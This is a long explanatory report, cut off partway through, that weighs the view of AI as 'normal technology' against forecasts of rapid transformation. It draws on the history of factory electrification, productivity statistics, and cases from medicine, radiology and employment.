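# The case that AI is not a transformative technology, and the replies to it

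## What "transformative" and "normal" mean in this debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Most of the current debate about its future is about large language models, which are statistical models trained on enormous collections of text. They answer questions, write computer programs and increasingly carry out long tasks without help. Many of the people who build these systems expect them, or their successors, to change the world more than any earlier technology has. Economists, computer scientists and social scientists are among those who disagree. Some think the technology has limits that its promoters overlook. Others expect it to keep improving fast but think its effects will arrive at the pace of earlier technologies, because people, firms and laws change slowly.

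People often call everyone on the "normal" side of this debate a sceptic, but the name is wrong for some of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the debate its best-known phrase with their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI transformative, and so do their opponents, but the two sides must mean different things by the word.

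### How large a change, and how fast

"Transformative AI" began as a technical term at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), used it for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most readers took this to mean something much smaller. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed business talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", and to correct the impression he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was far larger than any other on the chart, including those that came with the Black Death, the two world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions, which brought electricity and computers.

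Electricity was a major change, though, and many people who call AI transformative have it in mind. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) defines a transformative change as one that no group could in practice undo, however motivated and well supplied. Such changes vary in how broad and how extreme they are. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy but left most of daily life alone. Electricity affected nearly everything, and economists class it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. The Industrial Revolution was also broad, but it changed the long-run trends in income and health too, which electricity by itself does not seem to have done.

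Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call AI "transformative" if its impact is comparable to electricity's, and "radically transformative" if its impact is larger. Karnofsky's usage is simpler, and this report keeps it. Here, "transformative AI" means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and "general-purpose technology" means AI with an impact comparable to electricity's.

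Economists have added a meaning based on the speed of growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive when a year's world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. That means growth of more than 30% a year, measured from the earlier peak so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about twenty-three years at 3%.

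The case for expecting explosive growth starts from standard growth models, in which investment can multiply machines but not people, so the shortage of people holds growth down. AI that can stand in for a worker ends the shortage, because output buys more digital workers, who produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = AKᵝ, where K is everything that investment can increase, A is the level of technology, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. Research investment also raises A, though new ideas get harder to find, and λ/φ is the long-run percentage gain in A from 1% more research investment. Growth then keeps accelerating whenever λ/φ + β is greater than 1. One estimate for the United States puts λ/φ at about 0.32, so β need only exceed 0.68. The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that K includes a substitute for human labour in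 most or all tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu gave only about even odds that such automation, and explosive growth after it, would come this century.

A person can believe both that AI will matter as much as electricity and that explosive growth will not happen. Electricity changed almost every part of life, yet world output never grew at anything near 30% in a year. The economist Tyler Cowen holds a view of this type. In *Human life in a post AGI world talk* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area), he expects people to have to rebuild a great many things, including film-making. But he thinks acquaintances at the AI company Anthropic who expect all of it within a year or two are badly wrong, because "the human bottlenecks are slow".

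Even change as large as the Industrial Revolution can be slow. In Britain, that revolution lasted from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. The two camps expect very different speeds of change, as *AI 2040: Plan A* shows. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to hold AI back, yet Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced it to a wider audience, still describe economic growth "roughly doubling every year".

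### Four stages between a method and a changed economy

Much of the case that AI's effects will arrive slowly depends on distinguishing between things that people usually group together as AI "progress". Narayanan and Kapoor base their scheme on sociologist Everett Rogers's 1962 theory of the diffusion of innovations. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the whole scheme with the example of writing software.

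Invention is the development of a new method: researchers find out how to train a language model that can write code. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with the model built in. Adoption is a decision by somebody to use the product. Rogers, as EBSCO quotes him, defined it as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available", which is a good deal more than trying it once. In the example, a person who could not program before now makes simple apps with the editor. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through the economy and society, along with the rearrangements that make it pay. Narayanan's name for this in the case of software is "extreme personalization", presumably a world in which people have programs made to fit them where they used to buy one package in common with millions of others. (His slides split diffusion into early adoption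 and adaptation, but the sequence is the same.)

He attaches a measure and some brakes to every stage:

| Stage | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of models | Researchers herding into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | Experiments comparing people with and without the product | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
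| Adoption | Surveys of users | Learning curves, safety |
| Diffusion | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

The brakes in the last two rows make up most of what economists and lawyers would call institutional friction, which is delay caused by regulation, liability, professional rules, habits and the need to reorganise work.

Evidence about one stage therefore establishes little about the next. A model can top a benchmark and still make a poor product. A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but this is still not diffusion, because most of them may ignore it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users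 were using them on a given day.

The stages also feed back on one another. Narayanan holds that AI has learned what it can from internet text and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars had to. If he is right, slow adoption also slows invention. But if AI can learn what it needs in a laboratory, only the later stages are slow.

### Who doubts what

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the term "AI" itself in the sentence "AI will transform the economy". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. The AI researcher François Chollet has made a more modest point about ability, that AI cannot yet do any job from 2022 from end to end, not even a translator's (quoted in Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). A new model could overturn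 Chollet's claim about the present, but it is not obvious how it would affect Bender's objection to the concept.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects that over ten years AI will add only a little to total factor productivity. This is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and the usual measure of technical progress. He also objects to the direction of the field, which is a separate issue. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticises the aim of building autonomous systems that outperform people, and argues that developers should build tools that extend what people can do together. Someone could accept that criticism and still expect autonomous systems to have enormous effects, most of them bad.

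Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly. They do not predict that AI will stop improving, unlike skeptics who expect its abilities to reach a limit. They say explicitly that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe large language models as a social technology, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All of these compress a reality too complicated for anyone to grasp into summaries that large numbers of strangers can act on. A price summarizes the conditions of production, a census summarizes a population, and a language model summarizes an immense body of writing, so its user is indirectly dealing with the people who wrote it. Farrell and Shalizi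 consider it a category error to see such models as self-motivated agents in the making. They still think AI may prove comparable to markets and bureaucracies, as a further stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. By most reckonings, that would make it more important than electricity.

### The normal technology view, 2025 to 2026

In the April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor used the sentence "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that present AI is a tool, and that talking about it as a mind or a species adds nothing useful. The prediction is that large economic and social effects will take decades, and that people and organisations will stay in control while more and more human work becomes directing and checking AI. The prescription is that people should treat AI as a normal technology. In their view,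 keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor a scientific breakthrough, and governments do better to build resilience, the capacity to absorb unforeseen shocks. Narayanan and Kapoor presented all this as the median outcome, without probabilities, and declined to predict what would come after it. They observed that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have usefully prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

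Narayanan and Kapoor put the thesis more simply in their guide that September. They wrote that a long chain of causes lies between a gain in AI's abilities and an effect on society, and that the benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They added that many readers find this almost tautological, and that anyone who accepts this causal picture already holds the normal technology view. That seems too generous to their side. Hardly anyone disputes that people must use AI before it changes anything. The dispute is about how long each link in the chain takes, and a person could accept the whole chain and still expect AI to shorten most of the links. The claim that the process will take decades therefore needs separate evidence.

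Narayanan and Kapoor made a firmer commitment in November 2025, in a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed that if somebody develops and deploys it within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this to happen, and foresee many jobs in which people will outperform the best AI for at least another fifty years.

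In July 2026 Narayanan said "We're not AI skeptics" in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, titled *What will be left for us to work on?*. He called AI a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The 2025 essay had opened by comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which are one level lower in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's classification. If the July wording is deliberate, Narayanan now accepts transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense but still denies that it will come fast or leave people without work. He said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then improves on that research. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

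The latest version is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a research organisation, STABL, on 10 November and set out four theses behind it. They consider advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology with broad potential benefits. They expect the pace of social transformation to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI capabilities improve. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. And they want a wide range of defences against AI's risks, centred on resilience, which is currently the most neglected.

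The tone is more urgent than in April 2025, and the content has shifted a little. None of the four theses mentions decades. The claim that institutions will cause more delay than technology is a comparison, so it could be true even if AI remade the world in ten years, provided the technology was ready in three. Recursive self-improvement has also become a higher priority, and STABL now plans to measure progress towards it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they hardly discussed it because the obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system and can't be removed by redesigning it, though a footnote conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened.

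The word "normal" has critics on two sides. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk from 23 November, the education technology writer Audrey Watters (2026) objects that it makes AI sound like the next step in an inevitable march of progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America, and argues that people should ask who has the power to decide on a technology before they call it normal. She allows that her reading may be ungenerous, and it is on one point, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism and deny that "normal" means mundane. Her question about power still matters, since a theory of how quickly a technology spreads can leave open who chose it. From the other side, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asks in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* how the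 label can fit the future Narayanan himself describes, in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI.

### The opposing view

Those who expect a break with the past argue that once AI can do AI research, each generation of systems will build a more capable one, until systems can do the remaining human work, including much of the work of putting AI to use. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the group behind *AI 2027*, put the start of this loop two to ten years away and predicted that its products would make any calculation about what AI cannot do "moot". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is at the early end of that range. He wrote in May in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that a class of technology without precedent could arrive within two years, and Thompson reports that he puts the chance of reaching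 recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%. On this view, bottlenecks (tasks that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit the output of the whole process) reflect the limits of present systems and may not remain in later ones. Kapoor and colleagues call this outlook technological determinism and complain that it often ignores organisations, regulators and the rest of society. Its proponents would answer that they have considered these obstacles and expect sufficiently capable AI to overcome them.

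They also accuse the doubters of assuming the conclusion, which means using the claim to be proved as a premise. For instance, someone who forecasts small effects by counting only the tasks AI can do today has already assumed that AI will not learn to do the others.

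## The historical argument: earlier technologies took decades to spread

The first argument for the normal technology view comes from economic history. Several powerful technologies went on sale decades before they made the economy much more productive, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. Most writers who argue this way rely on one case, the electrification of American factories. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the Stanford economic historian Paul David compared it with the arrival of computers (a dynamo is an electric generator). Writers use the case to support the claim that AI's large economic effects will take decades, even if the technology improves quickly. Some people also read into it a claim about how large those effects will eventually be, which is a separate question.

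### How factories changed over to electricity

A factory of the early 1880s took its power from a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along each floor, and how leather belts linked the shafts to the machines below. The whole network turned from morning to night, however few machines were running. When a shaft broke, a room full of machines stopped, and sometimes the entire factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work called for, and owners built multistory factories around the engine, as History News Network explains in its account of David's paper.

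Manufacturers probably began to drive machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. Later, engineers divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The shafts disappeared only with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

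The table shows the spread of motors alongside productivity in American manufacturing. The motor shares come from David's paper and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), and the productivity figures come from Devine.

| Year | Share of factory drive from electric motors | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
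|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

In the twenty years when electricity went from almost nothing to half of factory power, output per hour rose by 28% and output per unit of capital fell by 30%. In the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72% and output per unit of capital rose by about 50%. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, so inventions in a few industries cannot explain the acceleration.

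Firms gained more from redesigning their factories than from saving fuel. Without overhead shafts, a firm could put up a light, single-storey building and place the machines in the order the work passed through them. Materials then moved faster and more reliably, and the firm could alter one department without stopping the rest.

Owners had good reasons to wait. It rarely paid to scrap a sound building designed for steam, and electricity was for a long time the worse buy. Devine reports that in the early 1890s a plant that used a lot of power could still run more cheaply on steam. According to David and Wright, the change gained momentum only after 1914–17, when regional utilities cut their prices substantially in real terms. An owner who kept his steam engine in 1895 was often making the right decision, so part of the apparent delay in adoption came from how slowly electric power improved.

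Changes in the labor market that had little to do with electricity also contributed to the boom of the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Firms hired more selectively, workers stayed longer, and the new factories suited a steadier workforce. David and Wright attribute the boom to the combination of electrification and these labor market changes.

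Not every country took as long as the United States to electrify its factories. Britain created its Central Electricity Board only in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its manufacturing was about as electrified as America's. David and Wright attribute this to a follower's ability to adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. The "forty years" that people quote for electricity therefore includes the time it took to work out how to design an electric factory.

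### Solow's remark and the productivity J-curve

David wanted to explain a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had described in July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The line comes from *We'd Better Watch Out*, Solow's review of a book on American manufacturing in the *New York Times Book Review*. The book announced a revolution in programmable automation, but its authors declined to show that the revolution had raised productivity growth. Solow thought they were embarrassed, as everyone was, because productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan.

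Growth in American output per hour fell from 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2% between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. In *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of his paper, David replied that people in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed several more mundane explanations. One was that computers may have made up too small a share of the capital stock to have a visible effect on productivity, in which case there was no paradox. David and Wright cite figures that support this for the early years. In 1979, computers provided only 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment.

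Productivity growth then picked up. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, put growth in output per hour at 0.83% a year for 1988–96 and close to 2% by the end of the decade. He called himself a cautious optimist. He expected the shift to a digital economy to take decades and warned that nothing guaranteed a good result, since firms can spend heavily on ways of working that they later abandon. The faster growth continued into the mid-2000s and then faded.

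*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, formally explains part of the delay as an error of measurement. To profit from a new general-purpose technology, a firm has to retrain its staff, redesign its processes and often change what it sells. These are investments, because the firm pays now for a benefit later, but national accounts mostly don't count them. The paper shows that this makes measured productivity growth too low at first and too high afterwards.

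Suppose a hundred employees make a hundred units a year, and the firm sets ten of them to reorganising the work around a new system. The statistics show a hundred employees making ninety units, a 10% fall in productivity. But the ten have produced a better way of working, which is valuable but isn't counted as output. Some years later the hundred employees make 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, and part of that rise is the return on the uncounted investment. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

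In symbols, the statistics understate the growth of total factor productivity by roughly

i·gᵢ − u·gᵤ

where i is the uncounted investment as a share of measured output and gᵢ is its growth rate, while u is the income earned by the accumulated result of that investment, again as a share of output, and gᵤ is the growth rate of that stock. When firms are rushing to reorganise, the first term is the larger and the statistics look worse than the truth. When the spending levels off and the stock goes on earning, the second term takes over and they look better.

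When the method includes the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software, it puts American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official level. This large correction built up over decades. In the early years of a technology, a firm that is investing wisely and a firm that is wasting its employees' time produce the same dip in measured productivity, so weak figures are compatible with either a later boom or no boom at all. Believers in rapid change can therefore appeal to the J-curve as easily as Narayanan and Kapoor can.

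### From factories to AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the argument broader historical support, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite him in describing how they expect AI to spread. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that some countries overtook others during past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies more widely through their economies, not by dominating the most exciting new industries, as is commonly thought. To do this, they needed large numbers of competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. In *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) concludes that no single country can monopolise a technology such as AI. Ding added in an interview with ChinaTalk that general-purpose technologies make an impact only if complementary technologies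 in many sectors adapt to them.

Put together, the cases yield an argument of this form:

1. Past general-purpose technologies raised productivity greatly only after firms had reorganised around them and inventors had developed complementary products.
2. This took decades.
3. Faster improvement in the technology itself would not have shortened the process much.
4. AI belongs in the same reference class, meaning the set of past cases used to predict a new one. (This is the disputed premise.)
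5. Therefore AI's large economic effects will take decades.

The history supports the first two steps well, at least for the countries that adopted the technologies first. Ding's comparisons support the first step but complicate the second, because if some countries spread technologies much faster than their rivals did, there is no fixed number of decades that the spread must take. The third step is seldom stated, and electrification is partly evidence against it, because cheaper power from better generating stations eventually helped persuade factory owners to convert. If AI improves faster than dynamos did, the period in which it makes sense to wait should be shorter.

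The fourth step is a judgement about what AI is, so no historical finding can establish it. The economists Richard Lipsey, Cliff Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed four criteria for general-purpose technologies, which David and Wright repeat: wide scope for improvement, a broad range of uses, use in many products and processes, and strong links with other technologies. AI easily meets all four, but so did the waterwheel and the laser, and Lipsey and his colleagues extended the idea to the factory system and mass production. David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand". More importantly, the criteria do not cover whether a technology needs people to run it or to find uses for it, so AI could meet them all and still differ from electricity in the one respect on which the speed of its spread depends.

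### Why AI might spread faster

Factories could not use electricity until there were power stations and wires to supply it. AI needs expensive data centres, but its users already have the phones, computers and networks to reach it. Offices also have no close equivalent to much of the old equipment that made factory owners hesitate to electrify. A law firm does not have to rebuild its offices to use a language model, though it may have to replace a lot of old software and procedures.

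People can also give instructions to a language model in ordinary language. The AI Futures Project argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that fitting it into existing work is "near-trivial". It says a lawyer, for example, can consult it as he would a paralegal. Doctors and other professionals have so far begun using it without waiting for their institutions to decide. The group also thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace and the cautious ones matter less. In its scenario, the adopters that matter are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. It concedes that adoption will be harder in industry where firms must build robots and refit factories.

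AI may also help with its own adoption, which electricity could not do. Engineers and managers took many years, with many false starts, to work out where to put electric motors. An AI system that could study a firm, propose a new division of work, write the software and train the staff would speed up the stage that took longest with electricity. The AI Futures Project expects advanced systems to help cut through bureaucracy as well. This reply assumes abilities that AI may not acquire soon, but the historical argument has to assume that it will not.

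The technologies in the usual reference class are all tools, so the list cannot by itself show that AI is only a tool. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that sufficiently human-like machines would be a new form of intelligent life, something people have not had to deal with since the Neanderthals died out. A more familiar comparison would be the arrival of many skilled immigrants, who can often start useful work within weeks because employers already know how to employ people. Neither comparison is better evidence than the factory case, because each assumes that AI will be like a mind or a worker, just as the factory case assumes that it will be like a machine. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet, which would weaken every comparison, including those that point to rapid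 change.

### Quick access, slow reorganisation

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can get AI quickly, but argue that access was never the slow part. Americans took up generative AI sooner after its release than they had the personal computer, but they have used it for only a small share of their working hours. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the slowest stage, in which whole industries reorganize, has not really started even in software, where programmers adopted AI agents very early. He expects work to look fundamentally different in a couple of decades, and thinks AI companies cannot design the new arrangements, just as electric utilities could not design factories.

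He also uses the factory case to argue against the idea of AI as a "drop-in replacement" for a worker. He says factory owners tried to replace steam with electricity in this way, and it "did not work". In Devine's account, however, replacing the engine alone was a real improvement for many mills, though the gains were small compared with those from a full redesign. A number of older plants kept the arrangement until the 1960s. The parallel is also loose because the motor replaced a steam engine, not the people who later redesigned the factory. A system that could truly replace a worker could also replace some of those people.

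David wrote in 2000 that for a general-purpose technology to succeed, a society needs new plant and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, forms of legal property, regulation, habits and tastes. AI starts with much of its equipment in place. Its use of ordinary language reduces the need for new skills, and it could conceivably help to design organisations. It is much less clear how AI would speed up legislation or persuade a hospital's patients and insurers to trust it. Electrification also depended on legal and political changes. American utilities had to escape the control of town governments before they could build regional networks, and British industry had to wait for Parliament to act. The replies therefore give good reason to expect a shorter delay than electricity's, mostly in office work, but weaker reason to expect almost no delay.

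### What the record can establish

David and Wright concluded that it could be too early to be disappointed by computers, and this modest conclusion is the one history supports best. A technology may have no visible effect on productivity statistics for twenty years and still prove important, so a weak economic effect from AI today is poor evidence against a large one later. David and Wright denied that the dynamo's history could be used to predict how fast computers would spread, or even that a surge in productivity had to come. Writers who apply electricity's forty-year figure to AI are doing what David and Wright advised against.

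The sample is also small and selective, since economists have closely studied only a handful of general-purpose technologies, which they chose because they had turned out to matter. If AI remains a tool that existing firms use, several decades is still a sensible first guess for the full effect, with large effects in some industries much sooner. The British case suggests that the later part of the process can take little more than ten years once somebody has shown how to do it. The historical record contains no comparable case for AI that can do most of the reorganising itself.

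The historical argument is even less useful for predicting how large AI's eventual effect will be. Electrification accompanied a decade of extraordinary growth in American manufacturing, while computers brought a milder acceleration that did not last. In his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that most office work now runs through the internet, but the effect on productivity has been small. Ristuccia and Solomou, economists at Cambridge, use electricity itself to challenge the theory that a general-purpose technology must permanently raise productivity growth. The effects vary widely even among technologies that everyone would call normal, and Narayanan himself places AI above those technologies by comparing it with the Industrial Revolution.

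None of these technologies caused explosive growth, but their history cannot show what would happen if AI ended the shortage of human labour, because none of them did that.

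## Case evidence of institutional friction: medicine, driving and law

AI systems have been used in hospitals, on roads and in law offices long enough to provide evidence about how quickly AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where mistakes have serious consequences, safety concerns slow the adoption of AI, and regulation often enforces the delay. They had earlier listed about fifty uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them or what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. They expect slow adoption to remain the norm in this kind of work.

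A case supports their claim only if institutions caused the delay. If the product did not work, anyone would expect it to spread slowly.

### The sepsis alarm

One of their examples is a program that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released it in 2018. The program repeatedly scores each patient's risk and alerts the medical team when the score is high.

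Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the program against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The program missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It also sent alerts about 18% of all patients, or roughly 6,900 stays. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

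Epic had reported 76 to 83% on the usual measure of such tools, while the Michigan team found 63%. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would get 50%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to how Epic built the model. Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, disagreed with Epic's definition of sepsis but did not call its analysis wrong.

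This is good evidence that a product can do well in its developer's tests and badly in a hospital, but weak evidence of slow diffusion, because the program spread quickly. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time the Michigan results appeared in 2021, presumably in part because it came with software they already had. Regulation did little to slow its spread. MedCity News reported in May 2026 that many sepsis tools have operated without any review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

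Hospitals have been slower to replace the program than they were to install it. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It scored 82 to 92%, compared with 65 to 84% for the original on the same visits. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The risk score needed for this was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital cannot just copy another's settings. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still running the original version.

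Bayesian Health, which sells a rival system developed at Johns Hopkins University, sought FDA clearance and spent years working with the agency on definitions, testing and monitoring. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency received the application on 6 March 2025 and cleared the device on 30 April 2026, almost fourteen months later. The trade magazine 24x7, relying on a Johns Hopkins press release, reports that the system has cut deaths by 18%. That figure comes from hospitals, so the review did not keep the system out of medicine entirely. The institutional friction in this case fell mostly on the company that sought clearance.

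### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious that within five years" AI would do better than radiologists, though he said it might take ten.

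Ten years later, American hospitals are short of radiologists. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*) that the number in practice has grown by about 10%. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of them open for more than sixty days. Average pay in 2025 was $571,000. The American College of Radiology calls the shortage a crisis. It also lists more than 500 FDA-cleared AI imaging products.

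Hinton has since explained that he meant only image analysis. That narrower claim had some early support. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* opens with CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But a model that does well on one disease in one collection of images can do much worse elsewhere. Slashdot's summary of Mousa's article, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, says accuracy falls by up to 20 percentage points when models move to a different hospital.

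The number of cleared products also makes the technology look more proven than it is. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 1,430 AI devices of all kinds on the FDA's list up to the end of 2025. All but 54 went through a streamlined process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Very few have had to prove that they help patients. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found registered prospective trials for only 2.5% of cleared devices and 0.3% of those in radiology. About half of American radiologists use AI at all.

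The profession's survival has at least three other explanations. First, American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and nobody has settled who would be liable if a machine missed a tumour. Second, radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, and spend the rest on things like talking to patients and teaching. Third, caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing and partly because AI has made scans faster and cheaper to produce.

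These explanations lead to different predictions. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which quotes him, argues that the technology is not ready. If Katz is right, the payment rule is protecting many jobs that a change of policy could quickly remove. The rule matters much less if Herpfer is right, because radiologists who read fewer scans would spend the time on their other duties. American hospitals cannot easily find out who is right while the rule stands.

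The shortage of radiologists is weaker evidence than people often assume. It shows that demand exceeds supply, which adjusts slowly because training takes five or six years. The shortage might have been worse without AI. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad, but the episode does not establish how many radiologists a hospital would need if it were legally free to choose.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

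The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu give a more general form of Herpfer's explanation in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*. They argue that employers pay for jobs, which are bundles of tasks, whereas forecasts of job losses usually begin by asking how many of an occupation's tasks AI can perform. Their paper *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* sets out the model behind the book, in which a job has two tasks and AI can do one of them. The effect on the worker depends on how much it costs to separate the two tasks.

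When a task is easy to separate from the rest of a job, the bundle is weak, and the human job shrinks as AI takes over the task. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives the example of travel agents, who mostly searched for flights and issued tickets. Customers could do this themselves once it was online, and employment at American travel agencies is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who remain plan elaborate trips for a fee, and their average weekly earnings have risen from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average.

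If a job's tasks are hard to separate, they form a strong bundle, and AI becomes a tool inside the job. In 2013 the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the chance that accountants and auditors would be automated at 94%. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, and official projections show the number growing 5% by 2034. The same projections show a 6% fall for bookkeeping clerks, who record transactions but do not interpret tax law or sign audits.

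Garicano gives three reasons why a bundle may hold together:

- **Customers are unpredictable.** A routine call to customer service may turn into a delicate one. Wu studied a Chinese firm that had used an AI model for two years, and a manager there said that switching back and forth between the model and human staff would cost too much.
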